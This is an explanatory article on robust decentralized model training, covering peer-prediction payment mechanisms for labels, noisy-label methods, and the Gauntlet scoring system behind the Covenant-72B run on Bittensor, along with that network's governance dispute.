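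The main results concern a server that averages the n − f gradients that agree best with one another. With convex losses, bad data add instability of the order of f/(n − f). When at least a third of the workers are malicious, arbitrary messages can add at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)). With 5 bad workers out of 15, the first expression is 0.5 and the second is 1. With 7 bad workers, they are about 0.9 and 2.6.

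The gap exists because an attacker who sends arbitrary messages can react to what it sees. In Boudou and colleagues' proof, the honest workers form two equal groups that send opposite gradients. The attackers send values near one group's gradients, so the server keeps both and discards the other group's. If one training example changes, the attackers see the difference in the messages and change what they send, which moves training in another direction. A worker with poisoned data can't react to messages because it has to choose its data before training starts.

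When fewer than a third of the workers are malicious, it is an open question how much more harm arbitrary messages do than bad data. In a simulation with 15 workers, arbitrary messages did more harm for every number of attackers from 1 to 7, but the data were designed to make the attacks effective. The comparisons by Farhadkhani, Boudou and their colleagues all assume a server, so they don't show how large the difference would be in a sparse network.

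Checking peers' inputs and updates could take away the stronger attacker's extra powers. Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. If a peer had to prove that its inputs are within an allowed range and that its updates come from a data set it committed to before training, it couldn't send arbitrary vectors or enter pixel values of a million. It could still use wrong labels, but these have a limited effect, so an audit may be worthwhile even if it can't detect them. The main obstacle is that such proofs currently need an enormous amount of computation.

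### Correcting labels at the peer

The harm from wrong labels also depends on how they are spread among peers. Suppose ten hospitals have 1,000 scans each, and 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) show that if all the wrong labels are at one hospital, the error is of the order of 0.1 × ζ²/μ. If each hospital has 100 wrong labels, the error is of the order of 0.1 × σ²/μ, where σ² measures how much the gradients of single examples differ within one hospital. Concentrating the wrong labels at one hospital is therefore worse than spreading them evenly if hospitals differ from each other more than the scans within each hospital do.

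Scattered mistakes are hard for neighbours to detect because no hospital stands out, so each hospital has to find its own mistakes. *Towards Federated Learning against Noisy Labels via Local Self-Regularization* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to do this. Most of them rely on the fact that neural networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples first and memorize the wrong labels later. Accuracy therefore rises at first and then gradually falls. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that this also happens in federated learning.

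One approach is to train only on examples whose labels are probably correct. In Co-teaching, a peer trains two networks. If the peer expects 20% of its labels to be wrong, each network selects the 80% of examples in a batch on which it has the lowest loss, and the other network trains on those. This makes each network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes, but requires about twice as much computation as training one network.

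Another approach keeps all the examples but relies less on their labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, penalizes the model heavily when it gives the label a low probability. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term that swaps the prediction and the label and is less sensitive to wrong labels. Other methods correct the labels, for example by replacing them with the average of the model's predictions from earlier passes through the data.

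Jiang and colleagues' method, local self-regularization, gives the network each image and a slightly altered copy. One part of the method mixes the two predictions and encourages the network to be confident, which makes it less likely to memorize a label that contradicts what it has learned. The other part penalizes differences between the two predictions. The peer needs no clean reference data and sends only its model.

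The method reportedly resisted label noise well at various noise levels on three standard data sets, in tests that used a server. It changes only the local training, so a gossiping peer could run it too, but may not get the same benefit. The method works only once the model's predictions are accurate enough to contradict a wrong label. A peer in a sparse network may take longer to reach that point, because it receives less information from others in each round.

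Correction may not be worth the trouble if only a few peers have noisy labels. In the very uneven setting of Peng and colleagues' 2024 experiments, which also used a server, plain averaging was 94.6% accurate with no wrong labels. When one peer in ten flipped some of its labels, accuracy fell only slightly at first, to 94.4% with 20% flipped and 93.6% with 60%, but it dropped to 88.3% with 80%. These figures don't cover the case where every peer has noisy labels.

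Local correction can also mistake unusual data for mislabelled data. A model may have a high loss on a scan because the label is wrong, or because the disease is rare and the model hasn't learned it yet. Sample selection would drop the scan in both cases, and label correction might replace a correct diagnosis with a more common one. A hospital can ask a doctor to check the suspicious scans, which its neighbours can't do. Local correction helps only with honest mistakes, because a saboteur wouldn't use it.

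### What a peer can observe

Some observations can distinguish a liar from a peer with bad or unusual data, while others can't:

| What others might check | Unusual data, right labels | Wrong labels | Arbitrary messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the update differ from most others? | Often | Sometimes | Not if the attacker is careful |
| Does it deviate in the same direction on two separate samples? | Yes | Yes, if the errors follow a pattern | Usually |
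| Does every neighbour receive the same model? | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Does the update match the data the peer committed to? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does an expert agree with a sample of the labels? | Yes | No | The labels may be fine |

Comparing the messages a peer sends to different neighbours is more informative than Zhang and colleagues' statistical test on two separate samples, which unusual data can also trigger. A peer that sends different models to different neighbours in the same round is breaking the rules of ordinary gossip, and unusual data can't explain that. To detect this, the neighbours have to compare what they received, for example by exchanging hashes of signed models, but in a sparse network they may have no direct link to each other. An attacker can also avoid detection by sending everyone the same harmful model.

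Checking the calculation doesn't distinguish wrong labels from unusual data, because both pass the check. To tell them apart, somebody has to look at the examples and know the right answers. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) warn that some applications have no agreed right answers. When people disagree about which posts are abusive, removing outliers can mean ignoring a minority's views.

Updates alone can't distinguish honest error or unusual data from attack, as Peng and colleagues' lower bound for a server shows. Suppose ten hospitals have similar scans, nine label them as type A, and the tenth labels them as type B. If the tenth hospital is wrong, the share of type B among the honest hospitals is 0. If the tenth is right about its own patients and one of the other nine has false labels, that share is 1/9, or about 0.11.

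The ten updates are the same in both cases, so any rule without information on which hospitals are honest must give the same answer in both. Plain averaging gives 0.1, which is off by 0.1 if the tenth hospital is wrong and by 0.01 if it is right. A rule that discards the minority gives 0, which is correct if the tenth hospital is wrong and off by 0.11 if it is right.

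## Paying for truthful labels when nobody holds the right answers

Some of the scans the ten hospitals disagree about have no confirmed diagnosis, and without a trusted server the hospitals may not agree on an expert to examine them. They can then judge labels only by comparing them with other labels. Economists call paying people on this basis peer prediction, and *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) credits the idea to Nolan Miller and colleagues. The payments are meant to give each labeller a reason to look carefully and report what they see.

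### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule, output agreement, shows two labellers the same picture and pays each of them one point if their answers match. Suppose half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and each careful labeller is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two careful labellers agree 68% of the time, because both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both say "cat" every time, they always agree without looking at the pictures.

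When two people answer a single yes-or-no question and report only their answers, any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a better-paid equilibrium in which the answers carry no information. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof of this result.

Output agreement also discourages people from reporting anything rare. Suppose 90% of scans are healthy, and each labeller is again right 80% of the time. A labeller who sees signs of disease should expect a partner to say "healthy" about 62% of the time, because most apparent cases are false alarms. The labeller therefore earns more by saying "healthy" than by reporting what they saw.

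### Subtracting the agreement due to chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved both problems by using several items at once. They had in mind paid online labellers and students who grade each other's work. The simplest version of their mechanism works as follows:

1. Each labeller labels several items. Two labellers have at least one item in common, but neither knows who the other is.
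2. If their labels for the shared item match, each gets one point.
3. The mechanism then takes one label from each of them for two different items. If these labels match, each loses one point.

A match between labels for different pictures says nothing about what either picture shows, so step 3 estimates how often the two labellers would agree by chance. With the cats and dogs, the expected scores are:

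| What the two labellers do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | Expected score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report truthfully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always say "cat" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both guess | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is truthful, the other guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is truthful, the other swaps every label | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both swap every label | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

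(A simplified formula in the paper gives 0.09 for truthful reports because it drops a factor of 2.) Labellers earn more when they work more carefully. If one labeller's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while the other's stays at 80%, both scores rise from 0.18 to 0.24.

The subtraction also makes it worthwhile to report the rare disease. Each label counts once in step 2 and once in step 3. A labeller who says "diseased" matches the partner on that scan about 38% of the time and loses a point for a chance match 26% of the time, for a net gain of 0.12. Saying "healthy" about the same scan would match 62% of the time but lose a point 74% of the time, for a net loss of 0.12. But averaged over all scans, honesty earns only 0.065 points per scan, so each point must be worth nearly three times as much to cover the same effort as with balanced classes.

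Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, truthful labelling is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more if labellers can't tell the items apart in advance. But guessing is also an equilibrium, because if everyone else guesses, a careful labeller scores zero despite the extra work.

A few trusted labellers who always report honestly would remove that equilibrium, even if the mechanism can't identify them. Suppose they make up 5% of possible partners and everyone else guesses. Careful work then earns a small but positive reward of 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009 points per item. But if labelling an item costs one coin, a point would have to be worth more than 111 coins for careful work to be worthwhile, compared with about 6 coins if everyone else is honest.

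### When everyone swaps the labels

Labellers who all swap their labels in the same way are paid as much as if they had all told the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh call this strategy "unnatural, and risky", and Shnayder and colleagues also think it unlikely in practice, because labellers would have to coordinate and would gain nothing.

In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) point out that no mechanism that relies only on reports can detect when everyone swaps the labels. They also show that swappers earn less than honest labellers if fewer than half of the participants swap. If 30% swap in the example with cats and dogs, an honest labeller earns 0.072 points per item and a swapper loses 0.072.

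That is reassuring about deliberate swapping, but hospitals can also swap labels by mistake. If most hospitals bought the same software and it reversed two diagnosis codes, they would earn money for wrong labels, and a hospital with correct labels would lose money.

### More than two classes

With more classes, the mechanism still works if seeing one label makes the partner less likely to see any other label. Shnayder and colleagues note that this condition fails for labels that people often confuse, such as "ape" and "monkey".

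Suppose a quarter of the labels are "ape", a quarter "monkey" and half "leopard". Two labellers always recognize leopards, but when one says "ape" or "monkey", the other picks the same word only 60% of the time. If both are truthful, they agree on 80% of shared items and on 37.5% of pairs of different items, and they earn the difference, 0.425. If both call every monkey an ape, they agree on all shared items and on half of the pairs of different items, and earn 0.5. The payment therefore encourages them to stop distinguishing apes from monkeys, even if whoever requested the labels wanted that distinction.

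Shnayder and colleagues checked how often the condition holds in 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other's answers to 104 questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. It can fail because, when one grader gives an essay 2 out of 5, the next is more likely to give it a 3.

Their solution, correlated agreement, also gives points for near misses. For each pair of labels a and b, it uses

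Δ(a, b) = P(a and b on the same item) − P(a) × P(b)

If Δ is positive, the two labels occur together more often than they would by chance, and the mechanism counts them as a match in both steps. "Ape" and "monkey" now match, so truthful labellers earn 0.5 and can no longer earn more by calling every monkey an ape.

A labeller who gives apes and monkeys the same label earns no less than one who tells them apart, so correlated agreement doesn't reward the distinction. It guarantees only that no strategy earns more than truthful reporting and that answering without looking earns less. Shnayder and colleagues call this informed truthfulness.

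The mechanism also needs information about which pairs of labels count as matches. It can estimate this from the reports, but the number of items required for its guarantee grows with the cube of the number of classes, so going from 3 classes to 10 multiplies it by about 37. Estimation also creates a weakness. Witt and colleagues show that if one of two labellers reverses every label, the estimate treats opposite labels as matches and that labeller still gets full pay.

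### Effort, independence and collusion

These guarantees apply to labellers who care only about their pay and effort. Shnayder and colleagues exclude people who want a particular answer to win, such as someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it business. *Evidence Markets* (2026) avoids peer prediction for a similar reason, since its participants verify evidence about outcomes they also bet on. It uses a language model as the default verifier and lets participants stake money on disputing the result.

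Most of the models also treat effort as all or nothing and assume that all items have the same likely answers before anyone looks at them. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016) relax the second assumption, because questions about different places in a city have different likely answers. They tested their method only in simulation, using reports from a crowdsourcing platform.

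Independence is harder to guarantee. Shnayder and colleagues warn that labellers may judge something other than what the designer asked about, such as the colour of an image's top-left pixel. If this colour divides the pictures evenly and two labellers both go by it, they agree on every shared item and on half of the others, so they earn 0.5 points per item, compared with 0.18 for looking at the animals. One proposed remedy is to check a random fraction of labels against the truth, but somebody must then know the right answers for those items.

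Colluders can exploit the same gap. They could agree to report "dog" whenever the image file's size is an odd number of bytes, and they wouldn't need to know when the mechanism pairs them with each other. If one company controls 40% of the names in a network and pairing is random, its names earn 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 points per item without looking at the images, while honest labellers earn 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.11. The company's names earn more than honest labellers once it controls more than about 26% of the names. Witt and colleagues' limit of one half doesn't cover this strategy, because they assume that each report depends only on what the participant observed about the right answer.

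### Experiments with people

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes an early experiment by Gao and colleagues on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and could see what each combination of answers would pay. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more than the truth, and were less truthful than people who had no financial reason to be honest.

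In that game some untruthful answers paid more, which Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction is meant to prevent, so it doesn't test their mechanism. But it shows that people find the better-paid equilibrium when there is one. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study whose participants didn't, but they had many possible answers, which made coordination harder.

Good behaviour in a short experiment is weak evidence that a payment rule will keep people honest. *Double or Nothing* (2014) points out that workers who do a few tasks for a few dollars can't be expected to understand the rule fully, and that people will look for ways to game it once a platform adopts it. A training network runs for thousands of rounds, which gives participants time to find a trick, and one who finds it can share it as software.

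### The same subtraction as a loss function

Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, applied the idea to training a model on noisy labels. They treat the model's predictions as one labeller's reports and the labels in the data as the other's. For an example x_n with label y_n, the peer loss is

ℓ_peer = ℓ(f(x_n), y_n) − ℓ(f(x_n₁), y_n₂)

Here f is the model, ℓ is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, and n₁ and n₂ are two other examples drawn at random. The subtracted term compares the prediction for one example with the label of another. A model that always predicts the most common label matches unrelated labels as often as it matches the right ones, so this strategy brings no advantage.

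Earlier methods with theoretical guarantees usually needed to know how often labels are wrong. Liu and Guo's main result is that peer loss doesn't. Suppose there are two classes, positive and negative. A fraction e₊ of the positive examples have the wrong label, and so do a fraction e₋ of the negative ones. Then

expected peer loss on noisy labels = (1 − e₊ − e₋) × expected peer loss on correct labels

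Noise shrinks the ordinary loss by this factor and adds an amount that depends on the model's predictions but not on the true labels. The subtracted term contains the same amount, so the two cancel. If e₊ = 0.4 and e₋ = 0.3, the factor is 0.3, so the model with the lowest expected peer loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest on the correct ones.

Noise still makes learning harder, because it shrinks the loss but not the random variation in a limited data set. Under Liu and Guo's error bound for balanced classes, a factor of 0.3 means the model needs about 11 times as much data for the same guarantee. The factor must also be positive. If a hospital's software swaps every label, e₊ and e₋ are both 1, the factor is −1, and training favours the model that is most often wrong.

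When both classes are equally common, minimizing the peer version of the error rate gives the most accurate model available. Otherwise, the model's accuracy is only guaranteed to be within the difference between the two classes' shares of the best model's accuracy. For a disease that affects 10% of patients, that difference is 80 percentage points, so the guarantee is almost useless. Multiplying the subtracted term by a suitable weight restores the guarantee, but the right weight depends on the noise rates. Liu and Guo choose the weight by testing on held-out data, whose labels can also be noisy.

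The tests covered ten small data sets and CIFAR-10. On Splice, a data set of DNA sequences, peer loss reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training, when the classes were balanced and 40% of the labels in each class were wrong. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, the gain was much smaller, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Peer loss did worse than other methods in some settings.

The theory assumes that every example within a class is equally likely to have a wrong label, so it doesn't cover cases where, for example, blurred scans are mislabelled more often than sharp ones. Liu and Guo left such cases to later work. More recently, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. A participant's score depends on how much its answer helps experts predict the other participants' answers, and honest answering is an equilibrium.

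### Payments in federated learning

*Incentives for Federated Learning* (Liu and Wei, 2020) turns the subtraction back into a payment. In its setting, a company with unlabelled images runs the participants' models on them and pays each participant by comparing its model's predictions with another's. If there are two equally common classes and the models' errors are independent, a participant with a more accurate model earns more on average. Without these conditions, honest reporting is still an equilibrium, but a more accurate model may not earn more.

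*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) proposes paying hospitals for the labels themselves, based on how much one hospital's labels reveal about another's. A hospital can't raise its payment by altering its labels without looking at the scans again, so it has no reason to distort them.

Witt and colleagues return to Dasgupta and Ghosh's scoring, which avoids estimating which labels are correlated. One version compares participants' predictions on shared examples. The other needs no shared data and compares their model updates, treating each parameter as a question with two answers, up or down. In a test with five participants and 672 images of circuit boards, the participant with poor data earned less than the others. When participants fine-tuned language models, free riders earned about zero and those who reversed their updates lost points.

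The free riders in these tests sent random or empty updates. A free rider that copied a neighbour's update would match its peers and get paid. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of value when participants' data differ. Witt and colleagues report that honest updates still agree more often than chance when data are very uneven, so honest participants can expect positive pay. But a hospital with the only cases of a rare disease may agree with the others least, and so earn least, although its data add the most.

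*Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence Functions* (2019) proposes paying for each data point in proportion to its influence, which is how much it reduces the model's loss on a test set. If the loss is 0.50 without a hospital's scan and 0.48 with it, the hospital earns 0.02 times the payment rate. Participants earn the most by reporting honestly if everyone else is honest.

Somebody must choose and label the test set, which brings back the need for an answer key. Each peer could instead test on its own data and pay others for improving its model, but it could then understate the improvement to save money. Influence also undervalues duplicates. If two hospitals hold copies of the same scans, removing either set alone changes nothing, so both earn zero even if the model needs those scans. The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, fixes this by averaging a peer's contribution over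 every possible group of the others, but with 10 peers there are 1,024 groups to evaluate.

### What still needs a coordinator

Even the simplest of these payment schemes needs someone to pair the labellers, hide their reports until all are in, and pay them. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a blockchain to do these jobs.

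*Hiding the reports.* Each participant labels a public set of examples and at first publishes only a hash of the labels, as peers do with their random numbers in Gorbunov and colleagues' audits. The participant adds a secret random number to the labels before hashing, because an onlooker could otherwise hash every possible answer and find the match when there are few possibilities.

A verifiable random function draws the pairs, using random numbers that anyone can check. In a sparse network, it has to pair peers that aren't neighbours, because a peer with only two neighbours could otherwise guess its partner. The chosen participants then reveal their labels and secret numbers.

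A smart contract checks the labels against the hashes, calculates the scores and pays the participants. A participant who sees its partner's labels first and expects a negative score might refuse to reveal its own, so the contract would need a deposit from which to deduct the loss. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment so that nobody owes money. In an open network, that would give every fake identity an average of one point per item for guessing, while an honest labeller would earn at most 1.18.

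Somebody must also provide the money, choose the examples and keep one actor from registering under many names. Witt and colleagues describe their design as a concept and have neither built nor tested it. They also do not settle who would combine the participants' models, but suggest choosing a participant at random.

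## Who measures contributions in open training runs

Witt and colleagues haven't built their design, but other groups have trained language models on strangers' computers, and some have paid the owners. These groups had to decide who scores the updates, who combines them and who hands out the money.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system called Gauntlet. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own currency, TAO. Bittensor consists of subnets, separate marketplaces that each pay for one kind of work. Gauntlet's subnet pays participants to improve a shared language model. The subnet is permissionless, so anyone can register, with any hardware.

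Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Every peer trains on public text and publishes a pseudo-gradient, a compressed summary of the changes that its training suggests. It has to do this within a short time window.
2. A validator picks a few peers at random and measures how much each one's update improves the model.
3. The validator runs cheaper checks on a larger group of peers.
4. It turns the results into a score for each peer. The scores determine the peers' pay and whose updates count.
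5. Every peer downloads the updates of the top-scoring peers, averages them and applies the result to its own copy of the model, so that all copies stay the same.

### Scoring an update by its effect

In step 2, the validator calculates

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where θ is the current model, Δ the peer's update, β a step size and L the loss on a random sample D of the training data. If the loss is 2.500 before the validator applies the update and 2.497 afterwards, the peer scores 0.003. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.

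β is smaller than the step that training itself uses. One peer's update is noisier than the average of many, so a full step along it can raise the loss even if the peer was honest. Lidin and colleagues also found that large steps ranked the peers less consistently.

In Gorbunov and colleagues' audits, peers ban any peer whose calculation differs from the prescribed one. LossScore rewards a different calculation if it helps, so a peer that processes twice the usual amount of text, or finds better settings, can earn more. The validator needs test data, which is easy to get when the training text is public, but hospitals would have to agree on a set of test scans.

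LossScores from different rounds aren't comparable, because the same peer doing the same work can score very differently from one round to the next. The validator can also test only a few peers each round. Within a round, however, peers that had processed more data tended to rank higher, so the validator uses only the ranking. It feeds this into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. As with chess ratings, a peer gains more by beating highly rated opponents, so the validator can compare two peers it never tested together.

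In a simulation with three peers, none of them malicious, the one that trained on 800,000 tokens per round soon had a higher rating than the one that trained on 400,000. The third peer's model was three rounds out of date, and its rating quickly fell behind.

### Catching copies

Peers publish their updates where everyone can read them, so a lazy peer could copy a good update and post it before the window closes. Someone could also register twice and send the same update under both names. Either way, the copy would get the same LossScore as the original.

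To prevent this, the validator assigns each peer its own piece of the data in every round. An update usually helps most on the data it came from. The validator therefore calculates LossScore twice, on the assigned data and on random data, and keeps a running average μ:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

The sign is 1 if the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 if it helps less, and γ controls how slowly μ changes. If an honest peer's update does better on its assigned data in 80% of tests, μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update does better only about half the time, so μ stays near 0. The peer's final score is μ times its OpenSkill rating, so a copier's score is close to zero however good the original update was.

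Only the sign matters, though, so a tiny advantage on the assigned data counts as much as a large one. A peer could presumably copy someone else's update, train briefly on its assigned data and pass the test with a fraction of the work.

The quicker checks in step 3 look for updates that are missing, late or in the wrong format. The validator also checks whether a peer's model is up to date. Each peer sends two parameter values from every block of its model, and the validator compares them with its own. In Gauntlet, every round moves each parameter up or down by the same fixed amount, so the validator can use the average difference to estimate roughly how many rounds the peer has missed. An estimate above three rounds counts as a failure. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures reduce it to 24% of its original value.

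### From scores to pay

To set the payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from every peer's score, squares the results and divides the money in proportion. The squaring is meant to discourage people from registering under several names.

Suppose two peers score 8 and 4 points above the lowest. The squares of these numbers are 64 and 16, so the peers get 80% and 20% of the money. If the stronger peer splits its machines between two names that score 4 each, there are three equal shares, and its two names together get only 67%. Without the squaring, it would get 67% whether or not it split. But splitting still earns more if each half scores more than about 71% of what the undivided peer would. That could happen, because OpenSkill ratings depend on rank and don't necessarily double when a peer's computing power does.

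The scores also determine whose updates go into the model. The top 15 peers get equal weight and the rest get none. Before averaging, peers rescale each of the 15 updates to the same length, so a malicious peer can't take over the average by sending an enormous update. They then keep only the sign of each entry in the decoded average, so every parameter moves by the same amount.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two remaining risks. A peer may do harm that its scores don't reveal (a backdoor is an obvious candidate), or it may get a bad update into the model before the validator has lowered its score. If 30 peers took part and the validator tested five per round, it would test each peer once every six rounds on average. A peer with a good record could turn malicious and send several bad updates between tests. The top 15 peers do undergo the less compute-intensive checks every round, but those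 don't assess the quality of an update.

### The first run, with 1.2 billion parameters

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Peers combined 15 updates per round, and validators could evaluate five peers. Participants received tokens with real market value.

For comparison, the researchers trained a similar model centrally, with 15 machines each processing 400,000 tokens per round. The open version learned faster per round during the first half of the run, probably because its peers processed more text than the standard script called for or tuned their settings. The exact amount of text they used is unknown but is estimated at 100 to 200 billion tokens, against 120 billion for the centralized model, so the run doesn't show that open training used data more efficiently.

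The finished open and centralized models were about equally good. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible way to continue a text. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the open model scored 71.4% and the centralized one 71.9%.

### Covenant-72B

Much of the same team then used Gauntlet for a model 60 times as large. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported the results in *Covenant-72B* in March 2026.

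Sending full updates of that size over the internet would take too long. Each peer therefore trained for 30 steps before sending anything, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries in its pseudo-gradient, with two bits for each value. It saved what it had left out and added most of it to the next update. With 20 peers, a round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

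Lidin and colleagues report that at least 70 distinct peers contributed over the whole run. They consider 70 a minimum because they counted registered identifiers, which can pass to new owners. But one owner can hold several identifiers, so the number of independent participants could be lower. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model, with a limit of 20 per round.

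Each peer was expected to have at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors. Anyone could join without permission, but few people could have afforded the hardware. At eight per peer, an average round used about 195 of these processors.

The model did about as well as two centrally trained models of similar size:

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
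| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so it is a low bar by 2026 standards. The models also had different training data, and Lidin and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Still, the openly trained model did much better than two others trained over the internet, whose training runs admitted only approved contributors. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, scored 32.7% on MMLU, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, scored 24.2%.

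The result is good evidence that strangers can train a large model together when most of them cooperate, but it doesn't show that Gauntlet can withstand an attack, because the researchers didn't stage one and nobody knows whether anyone tried. The validator left out seven or eight updates in an average round. Some came from peers whose work was poor or looked copied, and others may have been left out only because of the limit of 20. Lidin and colleagues don't separate faulty updates from malicious ones. Gorbunov and colleagues' test with ALBERT-large used a far smaller model but is more informative about attacks, because the researchers knew which 31 of the 64 machines were malicious.

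### What stayed central

The peers in these runs did the averaging themselves, but a validator determined what they averaged. In Gauntlet's first version, the validator with the largest stake published the list of top peers. It also supplied the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model that newcomers start from. Lidin and colleagues chose this design for simplicity and write that later versions could decentralize both tasks.

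Gauntlet also depends on all peers having the same model. In an earlier version, the models could drift apart somewhat, and when an update scored badly, the validator couldn't easily tell whether the update was poor or the peer's model had diverged from its own. This is a problem for using Gauntlet with gossip averaging, where peers' models normally differ during training and no single copy is the reference.

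Each peer uploaded its updates to its own storage at a cloud provider (Cloudflare, for Covenant-72B), and the other peers downloaded them from there. This avoids firewall problems, and the storage service records when each update arrived, which the validator needs to enforce the time window. But if the provider fails or refuses service, training stops.

The organisers of Covenant-72B also had to make adjustments during the run. Fewer peers took part than planned, so the organisers held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. Later, when progress stalled, they reduced the size of the shared update. A peer that ignored such a change would drift away from the validator's model and lose its pay.

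### How Yuma consensus combines several validators

For payments, Bittensor doesn't have to rely on one validator. Several can score the same peers, and a procedure called Yuma consensus combines their scores. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, explain the rules as they stood before an upgrade in February 2025. Each validator has a stake, made up of its own TAO and any that other holders have placed behind it. For each peer (Bittensor's term is "miner"), the blockchain does the following:

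1. It finds the highest score that has the support of at least half the stake. A validator supports a score if it gave the peer that score or a higher one.
2. It cuts any higher score down to that level.
3. It adds up the scores, weighting each by its validator's stake. The peer's pay is proportional to the total.

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a peer scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Only 25% of the stake supports 0.9, but 60% supports at least 0.3. The blockchain therefore cuts the 0.9 to 0.3, which lowers the peer's stake-weighted total from 0.41 to 0.26. This limits how much the third validator can raise a friend's score, but if it held 60% of the stake, its score of 0.9 would stand.

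Peers and validators each get 41% of the newly issued TAO, and the subnet's owner gets 18%. A validator earns more if it has a larger stake and if its scores have matched the consensus over time. Like output agreement among labellers, this pays people for agreeing with each other when nobody has the right answers. A validator could skip the testing and copy the scores that others publish. If nine out of ten validators did that, the consensus would rest on one validator's tests.

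Lui and Sun mention this "weight copying" but don't measure how common it is. Hiding the scores until every validator has submitted theirs would stop validators from copying the current ones. But last round's scores might still be a good guess, because peers that contribute well in one round tend to do so in the next.

### Who holds the stake

Yuma consensus protects against a minority of the stake, so it matters how many people hold a majority of it. Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another company in decentralized AI, analysed 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets together held 51% of the stake.

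Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was between 0.80 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Among the peers doing the work, the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.10 to 0.30. That is low for a system meant to pay for quality, but performance was measured by the validators' own ratings, and no independent test showed which peers had done good work.

As a remedy, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile of all wallets. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2% to about 20%. But the calculation assumes that owners don't move their stake in response. A rich owner could get around the cap with a Sybil attack, by spreading their stake over many wallets.

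The figures are also older than Covenant-72B and stop just before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards between subnets, so the concentration in 2026 could be higher or lower.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

The most public test of who controls such a network came on 9 April 2026, when Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of running the network alone. (Dare and Steeves had both been co-authors of the Gauntlet paper.)

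Officially, three people approve Bittensor's upgrades. Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controls all three approvals and makes changes whenever he likes. Dare also alleged that Steeves had stopped the flow of new TAO to Covenant's subnets, shut down some of their infrastructure, removed the company's power to moderate its own community channels, and sold large amounts of TAO to pressure the company.

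The news site Unchained reported that a website called Tao Papers published documents from whistleblowers on the same day. The website claimed that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two signatories had approved them within minutes. Unchained doesn't confirm these claims.

Steeves did not answer the charges directly. He wrote that the result would be the first subnets to run "headless", without a company in charge. He also announced "lock-based subnet ownership", in which control of a subnet depends on how long a team commits to keeping its tokens. Investors would see well in advance if an owner was preparing to sell and could back another team. Some users criticised Covenant for leaving without warning its community.

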